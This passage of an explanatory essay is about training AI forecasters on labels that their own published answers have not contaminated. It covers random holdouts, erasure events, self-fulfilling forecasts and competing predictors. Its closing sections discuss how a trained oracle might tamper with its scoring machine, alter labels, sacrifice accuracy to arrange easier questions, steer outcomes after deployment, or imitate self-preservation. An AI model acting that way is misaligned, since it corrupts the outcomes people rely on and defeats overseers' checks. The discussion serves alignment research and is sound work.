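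Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, because a holdout confines the harm to a small group, while an outdated or badly refitted score harms everyone who depends on it. They concede that this argument does not apply where it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. In that case k₁ is in effect infinite, and the hospital has to accept a worse score.

Chislett and colleagues compare two real systems to show where that limit might lie. SPARRA, a Scottish score, predicts whether a patient will need emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors use it alongside much other information, and the harm from not having it is probably small and slow to appear, so a holdout may be acceptable. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Withholding its alerts could kill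 someone, so Chislett and colleagues would rule that out even if patients agreed.

Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a score fitted to them may be wrong for everyone else. A score that people can't safely do without also does great harm when it is wrong, so the reasons for and against a holdout tend to get stronger together.

Most questions to an assistant about software libraries are much closer to SPARRA than to sepsis. A developer could exclude medical emergencies and similar questions from random withholding, but it would then have no outcomes for them that were free of the assistant's influence.

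### Letting suspect payments through

The payment company Stripe has used a random holdout commercially. Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes a model that scores each payment for fraud and blocks those scoring above 50. Stripe discovers fraud when a cardholder disputes a charge, which can take two months. A blocked payment never produces a dispute, so it has no label. When Stripe trained a new model by the same method a year later, the results were much worse, because the first model had removed most of the obvious fraud from the data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows mathematically that retraining only on cases with observed labels can skew the new model and remove the usual guarantees that retraining will converge.

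Stripe's answer was to let a few suspect payments through. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50 and would normally be blocked, but the company lets a random 5% of them proceed. If 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent, there were probably 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50, so the model identifies 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. In training, each of the 5,000 payments gets a weight of 20, because it represents 20 payments that scored above 50.

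The probability can vary by payment. Stripe lets through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with a score near 100. Each payment that goes through is weighted by one divided by its probability of going through. Varying the probability makes better use of a limited budget for deliberate losses, but payments that were unlikely to go through can then dominate the results. A payment with a one-in-10,000 chance has a weight of 10,000, and Stripe's accuracy estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

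An assistant's developer could likewise withhold answers often where this does little harm and rarely where it does more. The developer has to know the probability of withholding the answer to each question, and that probability has to be above zero for every question it wants clean labels for.

### How it would work for an assistant

Two experiments with AI answers in search show that withholding is practical. The Washington Post tested such answers on a random group of readers before launching them on its website. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* that 10,922 readers saw an AI answer above their search results and 26,639 saw only the results. Readers shown the AI answer searched 29% more often, and the share of their searches followed by a click on an ordinary result was 21 percentage points lower. If the Post used clicks to label articles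 as relevant, the two groups would produce quite different labels.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, withheld Google's AI summaries without Google's help. They used a browser extension that removed the summaries for a random group of participants and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked on 0.61 ordinary results per search without it and 0.38 with it, a fall of 38%. Agarwal and Sen later put the fall at 39.8%. The groups behaved alike on other searches, which is consistent with the summaries causing the difference. People without summaries were just as satisfied, and participants generally didn't realize what the experiment was changing. The survey did not test whether they found correct information.

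A chat assistant is harder to hide, because users will notice when a question gets no answer. Withholding works best where the answer supplements something else, such as search results, or where the assistant makes a choice the user could make instead.

Choosing a library for a new software project is a choice of this kind. Suppose the developer wants the assistant to predict which library a team would settle on without its advice. The procedure could be:

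1. Decide on the outcome in advance, for example which library the project uses after six months. A program can read this from the project's files.
2. Let the model answer as usual, and store the answer before anyone sees it.
3. Make the random draw on a separate server, by combining the project's identifier with a secret key. Put, say, 2% of projects in the holdout. The model never sees the key or the result.
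4. In the holdout, withhold the advice in every form, including follow-up answers and the coding agent's own choice of library. The agent asks the team to choose, then writes code for whichever library they name.
5. Keep the stored answer from the team, from anyone who handles the outcomes, and from the assistant's memory of earlier conversations.
6. After six months, record the outcomes and train on the holdout projects only, with weights if the probabilities varied.

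When the holdout is drawn by project, a team can't get around it by asking again. Hiding the draw from the model matters because a model that could recognize the holdout cases could behave well in those and differently in the rest. Christiano gives the same reason for random selection.

The outcome also has to exist when nobody reads the answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns something useful only if somebody tries the treatment when its answer stays hidden. Similarly, if teams abandon more projects when they get no advice, the remaining projects are no longer a random sample. The developer should check that the share of projects with a recorded outcome is the same with and without advice.

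### Where influence still gets in

A team that gets no answer can ask another company's assistant. Suppose 45% of teams would choose library A without any assistant, and 60% choose it after reading the deployed assistant's answer. If half the holdout teams ask another assistant that has the same effect, 52.5% of the holdout teams choose A. Their labels then overstate the unassisted share by 7.5 percentage points, and the measured influence is 7.5 points instead of 15.

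A developer who knows that half the teams asked the other assistant can correct for it by dividing the measured 7.5 points by 0.5, the share of teams that did not ask. This gives 15 points, and subtracting them from 60% gives the clean figure of 45%. The correction assumes that the other assistant is equally persuasive and that the teams that asked it resemble the rest. It also requires an honest count of those teams, and the surveys of crowd workers showed that this is hard to get by asking people.

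People work around experiments they dislike. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of participants to Google's conversational AI Mode for every search, and many tried to get around this with other browser extensions. Holdout users would be looking for an AI system rather than avoiding one, but some would also work around the experiment.

The assistant's influence can also leak into the holdout through people, as when a programmer there hears from a colleague that the assistant recommends A. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that doctors who have used a score for years may learn how it behaves and apply that knowledge to patients who have no score. They suggest, as one remedy, giving holdout patients a score based only on expert opinion, without telling doctors which kind of score they are seeing. A developer could similarly show holdout teams a fixed recommendation from before the assistant's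 release, though the labels would then include the effect of that recommendation.

Like any erasure, the holdout also makes a label independent only of the assistant's answer in that case. If the assistant has recommended tool A for two years, A has more tutorials, more job advertisements and more experienced users, and a team in the holdout may choose A for those reasons.

### Several oracles, several draws

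Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when an erasure event hides the first oracle's answer. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that hide the first and second oracles' answers. The first oracle learns to predict E(F | E₁), the expected outcome when its own answer stays hidden. If people then read the second oracle's answer, that outcome includes the second oracle's influence. The value without either oracle's influence is E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when both answers stay hidden.

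Competing developers could make this mistake without knowing it. Suppose two of them forecast the profit of the company from the earlier simulation, whose baseline is 6. Each hides its forecast in a random 1% of cases, and each makes its own draw. When one forecast is hidden, people still read the other in 99% of cases. Assume that one published forecast o moves profits as much as two identical ones would, to 4.2 + 0.6o. Both developers then train on an average label of

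0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o)

Setting this equal to o gives 10.39. The forecasts would settle at 10.5 without any holdout, so the two holdouts make almost no difference, even though each developer correctly applies the erasure rule to its own model.

If the developers share one draw, both forecasts are withheld together and the label is 6. For the library question, they could compute the draw from the same secret key and project identifier. Both assistants would then withhold their advice from the same project in every holdout case, whereas with separate draws of 2% this would happen in only one case in 2,500.

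Sharing a random draw would require competitors to agree on which questions count as the same, keep a common secret, and withhold answers from the same customers at the same time. It would also cover only the developers who take part, and anyone could still run a freely downloadable model.

### Randomizing whole groups

When answers spread among people who know one another, a developer can withhold them from whole groups instead of individuals. Stripe does this on a smaller scale by grouping payments by session. People often retry a payment when their card fails, so separate attempts are not independent. Manapat therefore recommends letting through all the payments in a session or none of them.

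*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses German job centers as an example. A model predicts who is at risk of long-term unemployment, and the people with the highest predicted risk get places in training programs. The employment service could test a new model in randomly selected centers. Because places are scarce, a person who gets one because of a high score may take it from somebody else, whose outcome then also depends on the model. Randomizing whole centers rather than individuals helps because it keeps most of this competition within one group.

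Chislett and colleagues also see an ethical advantage in withholding the answer from whole groups, since everyone in the same hospital gets the same care. But patients in different hospitals would get different care, and a few hospitals may not represent the country.

Randomizing by group requires a larger sample because people in a group resemble one another, so each additional person contributes less information. For groups of m people whose outcomes have a correlation of r, a standard formula multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 programmers per company and a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs 2.9 times as many people as it would if it randomized them individually. With 500 per company, it needs about 51 times as many.

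The developer can also use groups to test whether the answers' influence is spreading. It could withhold answers from 10% of programmers in some companies and 90% in others, choosing the companies at random. If holdout programmers choose A more often where most of their colleagues see the answers, the answers are influencing people who never received them. This comparison can't detect influence that affects all companies equally, such as a tutorial that everyone reads. The software market is so connected that no group smaller than the whole world is fully separate.

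### Testing for influence with the same draw

Withholding the answer at random supplies clean labels and also lets the developer measure the assistant's influence, because the only systematic difference between the two groups is whether people received the answer. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) develop a related test that a developer can use before deploying a model. The developer assigns predictions to cases at random and checks whether outcomes differ between the groups. Comparing cases by a working model's own predictions would not isolate the predictions' effect, because a good model gives different predictions to cases that already differ.

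For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p₀ after one prediction and p₁ after the other, they estimate the minimum number of cases per group as

N = 3.841 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

The factor 3.841 is the usual threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. If 45% of teams choose A after the assistant names B, and 60% after it names A, the formula gives 85 teams per group. If the figures are 50% and 52%, it gives 4,800. With groups of these sizes, the test statistic only just reaches the threshold on average, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Catching it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases.

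Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer that had placed recommended items on its page at random. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found that position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but detected no effect in the women's data (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was tiny and clicks were rare, so the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records and 9% of samples of 10,000. In the women's data, the test indicated an effect in at most about 4% of samples.

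The term "regions of indistinguishability" refers to effects too small for a given sample to detect. A developer that withheld the answer in 2,000 projects and showed it in 98,000 others would usually detect a shift of three percentage points in the share choosing A, but usually miss a shift of one point. Finding no difference would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant has no influence.

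The test can also miss effects that cancel out. If the assistant's advice makes beginners 10 percentage points more likely to choose A and equally many experts 10 points less likely, the overall share choosing A doesn't change. Testing beginners and experts separately would reveal both effects, but each test would have fewer cases.

### When recorded predictions can replace a holdout

Withholding answers is difficult in practice, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists several alternatives. The most ambitious is to learn the effect of predictions from ordinary records. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang train a second model on the features of each case, the prediction people received, and the outcome. If this works, the second model can estimate what would have happened under a different prediction.

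Estimating a forecast's effect from past records generally doesn't work, because most models always give the same prediction for the same features. Suppose each company's forecast has always equaled its baseline b, so profits are 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b. The records would be the same if the forecast had no effect and profits were 1.3 times the baseline, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish the two explanations.

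Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that a prediction's effect on the outcome can be recovered in three situations. In the first, the predictions contain some randomness, so similar cases receive different predictions. In the second, the prediction depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome otherwise would. For example, if profits would follow a straight line without the forecast, and the forecast follows a curve, any matching curve in the profits must come from the forecast. In the third, predictions come in a few distinct categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk", while everything else varies smoothly, so a jump in outcomes at the boundary is the effect of the category. The second and third also require the prediction's effect to add to the effects of the features, without interacting with them.

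In tests on census data with simulated effects, including the predictions improved the second model's forecasts if the predictions met any one of the three conditions, and even a little randomness was enough. If the predictions met none of the conditions, including them made the forecasts worse.

An assistant's answers are already partly random, because it usually picks each word by a weighted random draw. If it recommends A to 70% of similar teams and B to the rest, a developer who keeps the logs can compare the two groups to see how much the recommendation matters. This comparison is impossible if the assistant always recommends A. The method also assumes that a prediction given to one person does not affect another person's outcome, so, like an individual holdout, it fails when such spillover occurs.

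Even perfect logs of this kind show only what happens after people receive one answer or another. Like the comparison of successive model versions, they can reveal the strength of the feedback but not the clean label. To find the clean label, the developer still needs some cases in which people received no forecast, though it may need far fewer than if it had to learn everything from the holdout.

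## What clean labels leave unsolved

A developer could withhold enough answers from enough people that every label is what it would have been if nobody had read the model's answer. A model trained on those labels can still make forecasts that become wrong because people read them. In the simulation with 26 companies, such a model correctly learns that one company's baseline profit is 6, but announcing 6 to investors raises the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true.

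Clean labels also leave open what kind of model the training produces, since models with different aims can give the same answers during training.

### The reader is never in the unread world

Heitzig thinks 6 is the wrong number to give anyone who asks, because it is correct only if nobody learns it. An investor who asks for the forecast already knows that this condition will not hold once she reads it. People consult an oracle to be influenced by its answer, so he doesn't regard the influence as a fault. He is concerned that several answers might each come true if announced, and something then has to choose among them.

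In his example, a founder asks the oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. If the oracle announces 10%, her chance becomes 10%, and if it announces 90%, her chance becomes 90%. An announcement of 80% would also come true, but it is unstable, because announcing 81% would push her chance slightly above 81%. The oracle's choice among these numbers helps decide her future, and her question gives it no basis for choosing.

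The library question can work the same way. In the earlier example, where one programmer in five follows the assistant, 56% choose A if the assistant recommends A, and 64% choose B if it recommends B. Whichever library it recommends becomes the more popular one, although B would lead without the assistant.

Defenders of the counterfactual design reply that it leaves the model no self-fulfilling answer to choose. What the profit would be if nobody read the forecast has one correct answer, 6, which no announcement can change. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, make the same point about any oracle that ignores the effects of its own predictions. An oracle that considers those effects and maximizes its expected score has a choice. In their example, announcing either an 80% or a 30% chance of some event makes that forecast correct. The squared penalty described earlier averages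 0.16 for 80% and 0.21 for 30%, so this oracle would announce 80%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. For the founder, 10% and 90% have the same average penalty, 0.09, so the score favors neither.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defends asking the model a different counterfactual question during training: how likely an event would be if the model were to output q, for many values of q. For the company, the correct answers are 7.8 if the forecast is 6, 9 if it is 8, and 10.5 if it is 10.5. Each question again has only one correct answer, and a person can look at the whole list before deciding what to publish. The paper acknowledges that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. One difficulty, Heitzig points out, is that the developer observes an outcome only for the answer it publishes. If it publishes 6, it never sees what would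 have followed from 8. The random variation in published forecasts described earlier would supply some of the missing cases.

The defenders are mainly arguing about how to train the model, and Heitzig about what to tell the reader. A developer can accept both arguments by training on the clean 6 and publishing something else.

### Announcing a number that stays true

Bengio and colleagues propose a condition for the published number q:

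q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

Q is the model's predicted probability of y, given the information x, and "do(answer = q)" means that somebody sets the published answer to q, whatever the model would otherwise have given. A number q meets the condition if the model would still predict q after taking into account that q is published. The same condition works for an expected profit, and for the company only 10.5 meets it. For the founder's question, three numbers meet it: 10%, 80% and 90%.

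Some questions have no correct forecast, because the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose drivers take a road whenever the forecast chance of it being clear is at least 50%, and the road then always jams. If the forecast is lower, they stay away and the road is always clear, so every forecast is wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a computer-science version, in which a program asks an oracle whether it will print 1 or 0 and then prints the opposite. The only consistent oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, because the program then prints each digit half the time.

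In the design by Bengio and colleagues, separate software around the model decides what to publish, using criteria that people wrote in advance and can audit. If several numbers meet the condition, the software might choose the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If none does, it can choose the number that comes closest. For the road, that is a forecast of 50%, which misses by 50 percentage points. People can inspect this choice more easily than one hidden inside a trained model, but it is still a choice that people may disagree about. For example, a founder might welcome a rule that picks 90% over 10%, but her competitors might not.

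Heitzig would avoid the choice by having the oracle report a set of numbers. The set must contain exactly the outcomes that could follow if readers got no answer, or if they narrowed the set down in any way and acted on the result. He proves that a smallest such set always exists, and the oracle would report that one.

Suppose the oracle reports only intervals, higher forecasts never lead to lower outcomes, small changes in the forecast don't cause jumps in the outcome, and readers react to a range as they would to some number within it. The interval then runs from the outcome with no answer to the value that the outcome approaches if the oracle keeps announcing the latest outcome. In Heitzig's example, the founder has a 40% chance if she gets no answer. Announcing 40% lowers her chance to 31%, announcing 31% lowers it to 23%, and the sequence approaches 10%, so the interval is 10% to 40%.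 For the company, the oracle would report "6 to 10.5", though this calculation is not in his paper.

Set-valued answers need clean labels as much as single numbers do, because one end of this interval is the clean label. The dividing line between decline and growth is 80%, so if the founder's chance without an answer were 75%, the interval would be 10% to 75%, and if it were 85%, the interval would be 85% to 90%. A few contaminated labels that raised the estimate of that chance from 75% to 85% would turn a warning into an endorsement.

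The sets can also be too wide to help. For the road, the interval is 0% to 100%. Heitzig offers another version that includes every self-fulfilling number, which gives 10% to 90% for the founder. He leaves open which version is better. In his simulation, where ambiguity unsettles the founder, announcing 10% to 90% leaves her with a 41% chance, almost the same as with no answer.

### Competing predictors

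Someone choosing between actions can ask for a separate forecast for each. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, argues that a forecast changes the outcome through what people do in response, so a forecast that already assumes a particular action has no further effect. A programming team could ask how likely its project is to succeed with library A and with library B, then use the one with the better forecast.

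A predictor can now improve its score by influencing the team's choice. Hudson illustrates this with numbers from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose the project has a 50% chance of success with A and 25% with B, and the score is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. If the predictor is honest, the team uses A and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives A only a 20% chance, the team uses B and the expected score rises to −0.56, because the project will probably fail, as the predictor forecast.

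Hudson's remedy uses two predictors and gives each its own score minus the other's. Suppose the team believes the more favorable forecast for each library. If both predictors falsely give A a 20% chance, the team uses B and both score zero. Either one can do better by reporting the true 50%. The team then uses A, and the honest predictor's expected score is 0.22, while the other's is −0.22. A predictor no longer gains by steering the team toward a more predictable choice, because doing so raises both predictors' accuracy equally and leaves the difference between their scores unchanged.

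Hudson proves that whenever neither predictor can gain by changing its report, the team picks its preferred action and both predictors report honestly on that action. Among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only those in which one predictor's gain is the other's loss can achieve this. He also tested competition between predictors, using small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the chosen action. Their accuracy across all actions improved early but then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving.

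The proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. In one version of the experiment, the two predictions differed and the method still worked, but the environment was far simpler than a real project. The options also have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, so the forecast can still influence what he orders. A long list of detailed options is manageable because the decision maker can repeatedly compare one half of the list with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

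The method works better for a team choosing a library than for a public profit forecast, where thousands of investors each decide separately. The method's labels come from people who have read the forecasts, so they don't meet the counterfactual standard. Once the action is known, the labels are still free of the forecast's influence if the forecast affects only the choice of action. If a team read "25%" and stopped trying, the forecast would affect more than that choice.

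### Which questions are affected

Readers need different answers depending on what they can change:

| Question | What reading the answer can change | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| What is 4,817 + 2,964? | Nothing | The sum |
| How likely is this patient to have a heart attack? | Her treatment | Her risk without treatment prompted by the score |
| Which library should our project use? | The team's choice | A forecast for each library |
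| Which library will lead next year? | One programmer's choice, or the whole market if many people ask | The result after everyone else has read their answers |
| What will this company's profit be? | Investment, and so the profit | The profit after publication |
| What will I choose? | The choice itself | Depends on why she asks |

All the proposals give the same answer for the sum, and Heitzig proves that his set shrinks to a single number whenever reading the answer doesn't change the outcome. For the heart attack, the doctor needs the clean answer because it leaves out the effect of the treatment that the score should prompt.

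A programmer who asks which library will lead next year wants a forecast that includes everyone else's reaction to the assistant, since her own choice hardly affects the market. Labels with only answer-level independence give her nearly that. They can be the right labels for her even when they are too contaminated for the developer, who needs model-level independence to find out whether the assistant's recommendations created the leader.

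Predictions about the reader's own choices are especially easy to misread. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same kind of choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI's prediction rule never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants changed their behavior. An observer who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the AI had learned something about them.

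### What the trained model aims at

Clean labels determine which answers score well in training, but not why a model gives those answers or what it will do in situations that never arose in training. Several researchers debated this in 2019 in the comments under Dai's post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*.

Alex Turner raised the objection mentioned earlier, that the scoring runs on a physical machine, which the model might be able to affect. He wrote that making the machine hard to hack has the same weakness as locking up any system that is looking for ways to hurt you. Dai asked whether the risk wasn't much smaller when the computer only stored the model's answer and compared it with an independent label than when people saw the answer before producing the label.

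Christiano replied that gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error, would not push the model toward hacking the machine. A model that gave itself a perfect score would stop changing, but so would one that interfered with its training in any other way. He therefore placed the worry under inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective it was trained on.

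Dai then compared two possible models. One tries to reduce the actual distance between its answer and the label, and the other tries to reduce the distance that the machine records. They behave identically in every training case without tampering, so even perfect labels can't be used to distinguish them. He later added that the first model could be dangerous too, because it might reduce the actual distance by changing the label. If it had stored a forecast of 8 for the company and found a way to act on the world, it could try to move the profit from 6 to 8. The developer needs a model that reduces the actual distance while treating the label as something it cannot influence, even if it can. Dai considered this a rather unnatural kind of agent and wondered whether training could reliably produce one.

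Another concern was that a model might give a worse answer now to do better on later questions. A commenter named Ofer imagined an algorithm that scrambles a model after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. If the algorithm runs long enough, the surviving model will be one that keeps succeeding, perhaps by arranging easy questions for itself. Dai answered that gradient descent reduces the error on the current question and so discourages such sacrifices. Ofer agreed and withdrew the argument as it applied to common training methods, but thought it might still apply to evolutionary algorithms, which keep the most successful models.

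Evan Hubinger thought that ordinary training could also produce models that optimize for later questions, if such models are simpler or easier for training to find. Dai doubted this would happen with an oracle trained one answer at a time, because further training should remove the tendency. Christiano added that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimize, at least roughly, for one episode at a time.

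Dai's reply works if the sacrifice happens during training, where it lowers the model's accuracy. Rubi and Johannes consider the case where it happens only after deployment. Historical training data contain no examples in which the model's prediction affected the outcome, so they fit both a model that ignores its own influence and a model that would use it. Once deployed, the first might report its honest probabilities, while the second might try to make an earlier forecast come true when it had the chance. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honest reporting, because both models have to estimate the probabilities and the second needs extra calculations to exploit them. Rubi also thought models would more likely than not consider each prediction separately, but added that no gradient pushes them to.

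Under the erasure rule, a model that predicted 10.5 for the company in order to be right after publication would miss by 4.5 in every hidden case, and training would correct it. But a model that gives the clean answer of 6 may do so because it ignores its influence, or because 6 scores best in training while it pursues some other goal, and it gets the same score either way.

Selection after training can also favor steering. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways models could come to influence outcomes even if no gradient rewards doing so. A company that announces the clean forecast of 6 misses by 1.8, while a rival that announces 10.5 is exactly right if investors respond to its forecast in the same way. Customers who judge the two by their records will choose the rival. A developer that keeps whichever version users prefer creates the same pressure and breaks the rule of consequence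 invariance, even if its labels are clean.

Bengio and colleagues offer a more general reason to think a model with dangerous aims is unlikely. Causing serious harm through predictions would require many coordinated errors, such as underestimating a danger in one answer after another. They argue that few possible models make such errors, even among models with the same overall training error, and that training without rewards for consequences does not directly favor those models. By their theorem, the probability of getting a dangerous model is at most C × R, under certain conditions on the training process. R is the largest share of dangerous models at any level of training error, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

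These two values are only illustrative. The case for a low probability depends on the arguments that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues define R for models that start from random settings, but assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start from models pretrained on human text. Bengio's team thinks this pretraining may teach models to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. The estimate therefore doesn't apply to these assistants, even if all their later labels are clean.
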